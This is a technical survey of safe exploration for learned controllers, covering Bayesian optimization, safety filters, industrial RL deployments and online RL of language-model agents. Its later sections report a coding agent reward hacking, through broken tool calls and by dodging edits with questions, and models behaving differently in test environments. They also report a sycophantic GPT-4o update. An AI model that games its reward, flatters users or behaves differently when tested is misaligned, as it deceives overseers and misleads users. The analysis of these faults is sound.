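Their second repair, called LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision altogether. The engineers supply a *Lipschitz constant* L, which is a limit on how steeply the score can change as the settings change, and a limit E on the measurement error. After a test at setting a with measured score s, another setting a′ counts as safe if

$$s - E - L\,\lVert a'-a\rVert \ge J_{\min}$$

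The true score at a is at least s − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance between a and a′. If both limits are correct, LoSBO is certain, not just highly likely, to avoid testing unsafe settings. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose among the safe settings, so engineers can adjust β to speed up the search without affecting safety.

The artificial plant from the earlier sections shows how the rule behaves. Lower values of its criterion are better, so the signs in the rule reverse. Suppose that the engineers can accept a criterion of up to 1.5 and that measurements are off by at most 0.1. The criterion is 1.00 at the starting gain of k = 0.4. Its steepest slope within the acceptable range is about 3.6, so L = 4 is a valid choice. The criterion gets steeper near the edge of stability, but this doesn't affect the choice of L because the criterion passes 1.5 before the gain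 reaches that region.

| Assumed slope limit | Gains allowed after the first test | Worst criterion among them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 1.29 | 0.09 to 0.71 | **1.86** |

With L = 4 the search can get close to the best gain in six moves, and with L = 8 it needs about twelve. The last row sets L to the slope at k = 0.4, which is what an IFT experiment would measure. This value allows gains that break the limit, because the criterion is much steeper at lower gains. So engineers can't get a safe value of L by measuring the slope at the current gain. Fiedler and colleagues suggest getting L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Both can be wrong, but an engineer can judge whether a bound on the slope is plausible, which is hard to do for a norm.

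LoSBO did well in tests on artificial functions, but Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it always finds a good setting, and they suspect it would fail to in some unusual cases.

### Filtering single actions

A *safety filter* works during a trial. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to a state with no safe continuation. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, define the permitted combinations of state and action as a *feasible zone*. Every state in the zone must satisfy the safety limits, and every next state that is possible under the model after a permitted action must also have at least one permitted action. An agent that stays in the zone can therefore always continue safely.

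The unstable plant from the discussion of switching back to a baseline makes a convenient example:

$$y(t+1)=1.1\,y(t)+0.5\,u(t)+w(t),\qquad |u(t)|\le 1,\quad |w(t)|\le 0.2$$

Since full actuator force can contain deviations of up to 3, the filter permits an input only if the next deviation is certain to be at most 3. At y = 2 this allows every input. At y = 2.5 it allows inputs up to 0.1, so if the policy proposes 0.5, the filter can apply 0.1 instead. At y = 2.8 the input must be −0.56 or lower. The filter changes one action and lets the trial continue, whereas returning permanently to the baseline would end it.

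The size of the zone depends heavily on how much the engineers know. If they knew only that disturbances stay below 0.4, the largest safe deviation would drop from 3 to 1. Yang and colleagues note that, for similar reasons, hand-designed filters usually leave the agent a zone too small to do its task well. Other researchers have trained neural networks on recorded data to recognize the zone, but the result depends on whether the recordings cover the dangerous situations.

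An agent can enlarge the zone by exploring inside it, because new data make the model more accurate, and the larger zone then allows it to collect more data. Yang and colleagues prove that their version of this process never shrinks the zone and settles at a point where neither the zone nor the model can improve further. In tests on classic control tasks, it reached that point within a few rounds without breaking any limits. The theory assumes a plant without random disturbances and an initial model whose range of predictions always includes the plant's true behavior. It also assumes continuity, since otherwise data from inside the zone would give no information about what lies outside. Finding the best possible model is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in general, so the practical algorithm approximates it.

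A filter also does nothing to make the policy better at its task. It only makes it safer for some other algorithm to try.

Many robotics projects use simpler rules. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a person shows a robot arm the task once. If the arm strays more than two centimeters from the demonstrated path, the system can steer it back. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a preset recovery point and replays part of the demonstration. After eight minutes of training with these rules, the robot inserted a plug in all 50 test attempts, whereas a standard method given 20 demonstrations never succeeded. The rules are closer to an experienced operator's habits than to a feasible zone and have no formal safety guarantee, but they may well be enough for a slow arm handling a plug.

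### Planning for many possible plants

A policy with thousands of parameters has far too many settings for SafeOpt to search. Model-based reinforcement learning avoids this search by learning how the plant responds to actions and then training the policy on the learned model. The learner must then account for the model's errors.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this by drawing M different models, all compatible with what the learner knows, and requiring the policy to be safe on every one. The Bayesian stability screen for the simulated compressor used a similar idea, but it tested controllers that another search had proposed. Here the requirement is part of the training itself. Before each trial, or *episode*, the algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most reward on the average model, subject to two conditions:

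$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\ \text{ for every model } f^m,\qquad J_\sigma(\pi)\ge d_\sigma$$

J_c is the expected total cost of an episode, where "cost" measures harm such as collisions, and d is the limit on that cost. The margin Δ allows for none of the sampled models matching the plant exactly. J_σ is the expected total uncertainty along the policy's path, so the second condition directs the policy to where there is something to learn. When no safe policy can satisfy that condition, little is left to learn and exploration stops.

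For Gaussian-process models, Vignola and colleagues prove that every policy the algorithm runs stays within the budget with high probability, and that the algorithm stops after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. This policy is nearly optimal only among those the learner can reach from the initial safe policies without passing through unsafe ones.

The proof needs at least one sampled model to be close to the real plant. A sufficient number of samples is

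$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\left(1-e^{-n\left(B^2/2+\varphi\right)}\right)}$$

where n is the number of state variables, δ the accepted probability of missing, and φ a positive term that grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. B bounds the norm of the difference between the initial model and the plant. Even with φ left out and δ at 5%, a plant with two state variables needs about 160 samples if B is 2 and about 27 million if B is 4. With seven state variables and B at 2, the number is 3.6 million.

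The experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be very large and report that far fewer were enough in practice. That may be true, but there is a similar gap with SafeOpt's confidence factor, where the implementation uses a much smaller value than the theory requires.

In simulation, with five runs per test, the Gaussian-process version learned to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a moving cart. The main method stayed within the limit in every episode on both tasks and reached near-optimal performance, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both. In a comparison of three ways to draw the samples, one case had violations, with an average excess of 0.025 on the cart against a limit of 1.5. The reported spread matches what would result if one run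 had exceeded the limit by 0.13 and the other four had stayed within it.

In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car received a new command 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind tires without hitting them. The team measured safety by the kinetic energy lost in collisions and set a limit of 15, which allowed light contact. They first trained on 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes, in three separate runs. The car earned more reward than the original policy and stayed within the collision limit throughout, whereas the version that checked only the average lost more energy in collisions.

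These results are encouraging, but the theorems don't apply to the car because it used an ensemble of five neural networks instead of Gaussian processes. The published costs are also averages over three runs, which could hide a single bad collision.

### Falling back on a policy that already works

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the new policy act freely as long as an older, cautious policy could still finish the episode within the budget. At each step their algorithm, SOOPER, adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of what is still to come if the car takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget, the action goes ahead:

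$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Here c is the accumulated cost, Q is the pessimistic estimate, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. Ignoring γ, suppose the budget is 15 and the car has used 6. An action with an estimate of 7 goes ahead because the total is 13. An estimate of 10 would bring the total to 16, so the cautious policy chooses the action instead. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, which makes the algorithm switch to the cautious policy earlier where the model has little data.

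This resembles a safety filter, or the supervisor in the Simplex architecture. SOOPER adds a way for the new policy to learn from the switches. In the simulated training, an episode ends whenever the rule would switch to the cautious policy, and the new policy receives only the reward that the cautious one is guaranteed to earn. It therefore learns to avoid such situations when it can do better by itself. In simulation, the cautious policy took over less often as training went on.

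Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode stays within the budget with high probability. They also bound the total reward lost over all episodes compared with the best safe policy, so performance during learning can't stay poor forever. The proofs assume that the cautious policy is safe for every plausible version of the plant.

The simulated tests covered five tasks in which the plant differed from the one used to train the cautious policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five and performed at least as well as every competing method that also did. Compliance was judged by the average cost over 128 trajectories, so individual trajectories may have exceeded the budget. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when the researchers added random errors of up to a quarter of the maximum input to its actions, although the theory assumes a different kind of noise.

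On the real race car, SOOPER this time used a cautious policy trained in a simulator. According to the reported averages, it roughly doubled the reward and kept the cost within the budget in all five runs. It also improved performance safely in a repeat that started from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

A simulated experiment suggests that the cautious policy speeds up learning as well as keeping it safe. When the researchers replaced it with a simple rule that braked the robot, learning was still safe but slower. When they also trained the new policy from scratch, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

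Vignola and colleagues later compared the two methods on simulated tasks, with 25 runs each, and reported higher rewards for their own method at the same level of safety. Four people worked on both papers, which used the same hardware setup, so independent tests on other machines would add much useful evidence.

Both papers also assume a known bound on the norm of the unknown plant dynamics, or of their difference from an initial model. Fiedler and colleagues found this kind of bound impossible to obtain in practice for SafeOpt, which models a score function instead of the plant. An engineer may be better able to judge the errors in a physical model than the shape of a score function, but the proofs still require a numerical bound on the norm.

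### Compared with iterative feedback tuning

| | IFT | Safe Bayesian optimization | Safety filter | Model-based learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed at the start | A working controller and its formula | A safe setting, plus a norm bound or limits on slope and noise | Safety limits and a model whose error range includes the plant | A safe policy, data or a simulator, and a bound on model error |
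| Measured | Inputs and outputs over whole runs | One score per run, for each limit | The state at every step | States, actions and costs at every step |
| Guaranteed | Convergence to a point of zero slope, if every controller is stable | Every tested setting is safe | The state stays within its limits | The expected cost of each episode stays within budget |
| Growth with the number of parameters | No extra runs in a single loop | Exponential for a full grid | Depends on states and actions instead | Depends mainly on states, actions and data |

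The guarantees in the table hold only under each method's assumptions, and they cover different things. A limit on expected cost is the weakest protection for a single trial. If the limit is an average of 15 per episode, a policy could meet it with nine episodes at zero cost and a collision with a cost of 150 in the tenth. That may be acceptable for a model car among tires but not for a pressure vessel, where engineers would want a limit on the state at every moment. Both 2026 papers list such limits as future work.

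IFT needs the least prior knowledge, and it estimates the gradient of performance with respect to the controller's settings while the current controller stays in place. SafeOpt has to install each candidate controller to test it, and each run yields little more than a score. But SafeOpt doesn't need a linear plant, and it can find good settings far from the current ones, whereas IFT would stop at the nearest stationary point.

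The drone's grid had 100 values for each gain, so a third gain would bring it to a million combinations, and six gains to a trillion. Searching a grid that large is a burden on the computer, and Fiedler and colleagues offer a variant of LoSBO that avoids the grid in moderate dimensions by searching continuously. The number of real tests can also grow quickly. In the drone experiment, changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could alter the performance a great deal, and the search range for each gain was 0.7 wide. Dividing that range into steps of 0.05 gives 196 squares to learn about with two gains, and about 7.5 million cells with six. SafeOpt needed only 30 tests because it could ignore most of the squares, but this would not help enough for a controller with dozens of settings.

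Model-based learning can handle large policies because most of the training takes place on the computer. The model is harder to scale. The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the work. Both race-car teams switched to neural networks for this reason, and lost the formal guarantee as a result.

For a PID loop with three settings on a nearly linear plant, IFT with a separate stability test still looks like the simpler choice. Learned policies are more attractive for machines like the race car, which no short formula could control adequately. Even for these machines, both 2026 methods assume that someone returns the machine to a starting position after every episode, which is easy with a toy-sized car but not with a running distillation column.

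## Learned controllers in working industrial plants

Engineers cannot reset a data center after every trial, because its servers need constant cooling. Several teams have nevertheless let learned controllers run data centers, large buildings and chemical plants. The teams allowed little exploration on the real equipment, and some trained their controllers entirely in simulators or on previously recorded data.

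### Three hours of random changes in a data center

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes work on a Google server floor where dozens of air handling units cool hot air with chilled water and blow it back between the server racks. Each unit has two inputs, fan speed and water valve opening, and used to have its own hand-tuned PID controller. The researchers wanted one controller to coordinate all the units, so they needed to know how each input affected nearby temperatures and air pressures.

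To find out, they let every fan and valve wander at random for three hours. Every 30 seconds each input u changed as follows:

$$u(t+1)=\max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u(t)+v(t))\big)$$

Here v(t) is a random number between −Δ and Δ. The researchers set u_min and u_max from past operation, and they capped the size of each change because large jumps can wear out the hardware.

During those three hours the fans and valves did not respond to the temperature, so the loop was open, which Solvay did not allow on its critical loops. The limits also applied only to the inputs, which keeps the temperatures acceptable as long as the servers give off about as much heat as in the past. Lazic and colleagues don't describe who or what could have taken back control.

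They fitted a linear model to the recordings, and the new controller used it to recalculate the best inputs every 30 seconds, within the same limits. For comparison, they also ran the floor for about a day each with two other models. The first was fitted to a week of recordings under the PID controllers, and under similar conditions its running costs were 7% higher. The second was fitted to three hours in which the controller always did what looked best so far, and its running costs were 27% higher. The week of PID recordings held 56 times as much data, but the PID controllers had kept the floor so steady that there was little to learn from it, the same problem that calm periods cause in adaptive control.

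The researchers then compared one day of the new controller with a week of PID control. With the same temperature targets, the new controller cut the cost of power and water by 6%. A version that directly controlled the air temperature at the racks cut the cost by about 9%. The PID controllers were still cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. Lazic and colleagues say that measuring the savings precisely would require longer experiments.

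They call their method reinforcement learning, though it could equally be called predictive control with a fitted model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-center cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it does more than predictive control.

### Live trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane. A learning agent ran two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One served a university campus, and the other a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

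The learner had 12 inputs, such as the water temperature of each chiller (40 to 52°F) and the number of pumps running (one to three). Many were setpoints, which the plant's existing controllers then tracked. Every five minutes the computer did the following:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of inputs that satisfied 59 fixed limits.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict the energy use of each combination, along with 24 measurements that also had limits.
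3. Discard every combination likely to break one of those limits, with a safety margin that grew with the disagreement between the networks.
4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases, choose a promising but uncertain one instead.

This works out to about 14 exploratory choices a day. The limits on inputs were certain to hold, but keeping measurements within their limits depended on the predictions being right. The learner broke the measurement limits about as often as the existing rule-based controller did.

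The rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the learner could take over. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the learner broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Trane and the researchers could also stop the learner at any time, and someone at Trane then had to switch it on again by hand.

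The system retrained its networks every day, so the policy kept changing. The team checked each new model against a few dozen known relationships instead of running a stability test. For example, running two chillers when one is enough should use more energy. Early models failed these checks because their predictions did not depend on the control inputs. The rule-based controller had kept many of these inputs constant, so a network could predict its data well from the other measurements alone. The team eventually discarded that controller's data, about ten times as much as the learner had produced, and trained only on the learner's data.

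Each trial lasted three months, and the two controllers alternated daily. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Energy use was 9% lower under the learning controller on the campus and 13% lower in the mixed-use building. The alternating days make this a much stronger comparison than one day against one week, and Trane had also tuned the rule-based controller beforehand. The savings grew over time, but learning may not explain all of the increase, because the team was also fixing software and the weather was changing.

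A safety limit depends on the sensor used to enforce it. In one case, the supply water could be at most 45°F according to the main sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main one, so the learner set the chiller to 47°F and the main sensor showed 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did respect the limit as written. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behavior would have sent out water that was too warm.

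### A distillation column run by reinforcement learning

The evidence for the next case comes from company reports. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) and the chemical company JSR announced that reinforcement learning had controlled a distillation column at a JSR plant for 35 days in January and February 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had previously adjusted two valves by hand to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible, because PID and more advanced automatic control had not managed to do this.

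The controller learned in a simulator built from the plant's design information. The companies then checked it against past recordings, including how it would have acted when problems occurred, and against live data. Experienced operators judged its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later account with staff interviews, operators first typed in the proposed valve settings themselves, and the engineers connected the controller directly only after that.

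The plant's interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and its emergency shutdown systems stayed in place. Staff could stop the learned controller and return to normal operation. Operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether to stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. The companies do not publish the permitted valve ranges and mention no deliberate exploration on the real column.

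Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing, and that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. The comparison is with earlier steam use, so differences in weather or raw materials could explain part of this large saving.

In its 2023 announcement, the company said that the same control model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presented this as evidence of robustness. That is hard to reconcile with its later account, in which a new version of the model started up after that shutdown, in April 2022. If the later account is correct, the year of operation is weaker evidence of how well a single fixed controller copes with a changed plant.

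### Compared with the column at Solvay

| | Solvay, 1990s | JSR, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Control beforehand | A mediocre PID controller | Operators moving two valves by hand |
| What the engineers changed | The PID settings | The whole rule for moving the valves |
| Where learning took place | On the running column | In a simulator |
| Time needed | At least 60 hours of experiments | An 18-month project, including the 35-day trial |
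| Way back | The old PID settings | Normal operation without the learned controller |

Reinforcement learning produced a controller that could coordinate two valves and balance several aims, a job nobody had been able to automate. IFT could not have started there because it needs a working controller to adjust. But the JSR project needed a simulator of the plant, whereas Solvay's engineers did not need a model. A PID controller is also much easier to inspect than a learned one, and the JSR team relied on tests and the judgment of people who knew the column to check theirs.

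The main precautions are familiar from IFT. Engineers examine a new controller before it takes over and keep the old way of running the plant available. The learned controller has since become the baseline. The plant's staff are working on a better model and say they will go back to the current one if the new one doesn't work.

### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for the air-cooling units of a large working data center. Offline reinforcement learning uses existing recordings, so the learner tries nothing new on the plant during training. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, they report savings of 14% to 21% of the cooling system's energy, with no violations of safety or operating limits. The result is notable because both Google teams had found that recordings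 of their old controllers were a poor basis for learning.

Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learned controllers were running the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company again trained them in a simulator before introducing them in three phases. Yokogawa's own early figures, from before its evaluation was complete, show 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its plant control system that supports AI control.

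*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a less successful trial, in which a learned controller ran the heating network of a research factory for three days. Every three minutes the controller chose one of three options for each of four components: two units that generate both heat and electricity, a boiler and a heat store. Once started, a generating unit had to run for at least three hours. If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range (45 to 85°C during production), the old rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range.

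| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | **7.2** | **8.3** | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature, °C | 1.1 | **0.9** | **1.1** | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | **72.1%** | **74.7%** | 72.4% |

The learned controller did better than the rules on all three measures over 90 simulated days, but worse on all three in the factory. The real trials lasted only three days each and began from different conditions, so the difference in cost could be chance, but the tripled temperature shortfall is less likely to be. In a two-day check, the simulator's gas and electricity totals had been within 6% of the measured ones, which evidently wasn't accurate enough.

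A controller trained in simulation can also work well in a real building. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a trial of one by Silvestri and colleagues. Over a two-month cooling season, it controlled the indoor temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller, without using more energy.

Lademann and colleagues think learning on the real heating network is feasible, but only with methods for safe exploration. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) says learned controllers are rare in process plants because of a lack of certification. It proposes approving a finished controller only when the probability of a wrong approval is under control, with a conventional controller as the fallback. Its tests used a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant.

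### What the engineers decided beforehand

In all these deployments, engineers chose the inputs and the criterion before the learning began. Lazic and colleagues set the target temperatures and pressures and decided how heavily to weigh errors against fan and water use. Luo and colleagues used energy consumption as the criterion. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute that developed the column's algorithm with Yokogawa, called reward design the key to reinforcement learning and credited the controller's reliability to the process knowledge built into it.

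Choosing a criterion beforehand doesn't ensure that it captures what the engineers want. In the research factory, the learned controller never used the second generating unit and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging. This helped keep the system stable but made no use of changes in electricity prices, which are one of the main reasons for having the store. Lademann and colleagues suspect that the causes were the weights in the reward, the low value it gave to later savings, and the lack of forecasts.

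Writing down the limits took a lot of work too. Building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of the limits they wrote for Luo and colleagues conflicted, leaving no permitted action. Others forbade things the rule-based controller did routinely, and the team worked with Trane to relax them. On a coarse grid, the 12 inputs allow about 10 million combinations, which the limits reduced to roughly 100,000.

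The team also withheld some decisions from the learner because their effects last too long. The learner could not change the order in which the chillers start, which affects the plant for weeks. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run, since a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours. For the remaining inputs, the learner only had to look 5 to 15 minutes ahead, so it could usually correct a poor choice soon afterwards.

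## Updating a language-model agent from live use

Some companies now tune language models while people are using them. A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its *weights*, usually billions of adjustable numbers, determine how likely each next token is. The company records how users react, calculates a change to the weights, and puts the new version into service, sometimes within hours. This is online reinforcement learning, and the vocabulary of plant tuning fits it fairly well. The table covers two models from Cursor, which makes a code editor, and one from OpenAI:

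| | Cursor Tab | Cursor Composer | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Model that suggests the next edit | Model that edits files and runs commands | Chat model |
| Plant | Programmer and code | Programmer, code and computer | Users and their conversations |
| Criterion | Suggestions accepted and rejected | Score based on users' responses | Mix of scores, including thumbs up and thumbs down |
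| Step | One update every 1.5 to 2 hours | One update every five hours at the fastest | A major update every two to three months |

Unlike a distillation column, these plants include people, whose habits and expectations can change in response to the controller.

### Suggestions that users accept or reject

As a programmer types, Cursor's Tab model predicts the next edit and may display it as a suggestion. Pressing the Tab key accepts it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from September 2025, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

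$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor uses a policy gradient method, and the randomness in the model's output provides the exploration. The gradient estimate is unbiased only if the data come from the version that Cursor is about to update, so after each update the company has to deploy the new version and collect fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor receives more than 400 million requests a day, so at least 25 million arrive in that time, compared with 1,200 measurements in one of Solvay's experiments.

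The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which Cursor had designed the reward to encourage.

Exploration is fairly safe here because a suggestion changes nothing until the programmer accepts it. The programmer acts as a safety filter, at least for mistakes that are easy to see.

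### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

Composer has more freedom, since it can edit several files and run terminal commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe its update cycle in a post from March 2026:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Calculate a change to all the weights.
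4. Run the new version on a set of standard tests, and deploy it if no score has dropped significantly.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but it finds the computer much easier to simulate than the user. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it. This could also make the tests in the fourth step less reliable.

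Cursor measured the gains with an A/B test, in which some users got the new version while others kept the old one. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the codebase is also only a rough measure of quality, because an edit with an unnoticed security hole can stay too.

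The team found two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer exploited a fault in the reward. At first the team discarded every example in which Composer made an invalid *tool call*, meaning a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure −1, an attempt with success probability p earns 2p − 1 on average. A discarded example counts as zero, so training favors a broken call whenever p is below one half. Tab's reward deliberately gave zero for showing nothing, but the team had given Composer a similar option by accident. It fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

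The other fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favored editing over asking. The team saw in its monitoring that the edit rate was falling and changed the reward before Composer largely stopped editing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when the work doesn't get done. That seems right for broken tool calls, but this check fails for faults that users like and for those that take longer than the training cycle to appear. Users usually respond to Composer within an hour, so with a five-hour cycle, learning stays slower than this part of the plant. Code that becomes hard to maintain after six months affects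 the reward far too late.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. The update had a fault that users liked. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users also complained that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

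The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The checks before release gave these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets, including tests of behavior | Generally good |
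| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the behavior "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | **Not part of the release process** |

OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests include thumbs ratings, and the training had just rewarded the model for the same kind of ratings, so a version that earned them by flattery would do well in both training and testing. The throttle-valve experiments had a similar weakness, because a test based on average error could not show that overshoot had become much worse.

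OpenAI reversed the update in two stages. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and late that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. The baseline was available and still worked, but users had the new version for several days, and restoring the old one could not undo decisions they had already made on the new version's advice.

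OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems, even when A/B results look good. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### How far apart are two policies?

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. An engineer can check such an expectation by comparing the Vinnicombe gap between two controllers with the measured stability margin. Developers of language models can measure a distance too. A common choice is the *total variation* between the two policies' action probabilities p and q in the same situation:

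$$D_{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

This is the amount of probability that must move between actions to turn p into q. If it is 1%, the two policies can share a source of random numbers so that they choose the same action 99% of the time.

Small differences add up over a long task. If the distance is at most α at every step, the probability that the two policies have made different choices by step t is at most

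$$1-(1-\alpha)^t$$

as Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, show in a proof. With α at 1%, this comes to 10% after 10 steps, 39% after 50 and 87% after 200. To keep it below 10% over 200 steps, α would have to be about 0.05%.

The 87% is an upper limit that a policy can reach. Suppose the new version of an agent has a 1% chance at each step of running a command that the old version never ran. Over 200 steps, it has an 87% chance of running the command at least once. If instead the old version chose between two harmless options with equal probability and the new one favors one of them by 51 to 49, the total variation distance per step is again 1%, but the distance between the complete 200-step records is only about 11%.

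The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* distinguishes between these cases:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

KL divergences add up over the steps of a task, and the total variation is at most the square root of half the total KL divergence. With the old policy as p, the 51-to-49 shift has a KL divergence of 0.0002 per step and 0.04 over 200 steps, so the total variation is at most 14%. The new command has a KL divergence of 0.01 per step and 2.0 over 200 steps, which only limits the total variation to 100%, its maximum possible value.

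### The trust-region bound

Developers want to predict from recordings of the old policy whether a new one will earn more reward. This gets harder once the new policy reaches situations that the old one rarely encountered. Schulman and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

$$\eta(\pi_{new})\;\ge\;L(\pi_{new})-\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here η is the expected total reward, and L is the prediction of η from situations the old policy visited. α is the largest total variation between the two policies in any situation. The factor γ again gives later rewards less weight, and ε is the largest amount by which an action can be better or worse than the old policy's average. L already accounts for the first difference between the two policies, so the error comes from two or more differences, which is why α is squared.

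With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the possible error is about 4 at a distance of 1% and about 0.04 at 0.1%. Making the step ten times shorter therefore cuts the possible error a hundredfold but the predicted gain only about tenfold. If the predictions are exact, a short enough step in a promising direction is certain to increase the reward. The policies within the permitted distance form a *trust region*.

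In practice, the steps the theorem allows are very small. Schulman and colleagues therefore chose a larger limit and applied it to the average KL divergence instead of the worst case. This worked well for simulated walking robots and Atari games, but it gives up the guarantee. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that no limit on the average can bound the worst case. A model could behave completely differently in one situation in a million and exactly as before in all the others, and the average would hardly change.

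Long texts cause another problem because the possible error grows with the square of their length. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, Li and colleagues calculate that the standard bound allows an error of 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Their own best bound reduces this to 8.2, still more than the maximum reward. A much smaller update could bring that bound below 1.

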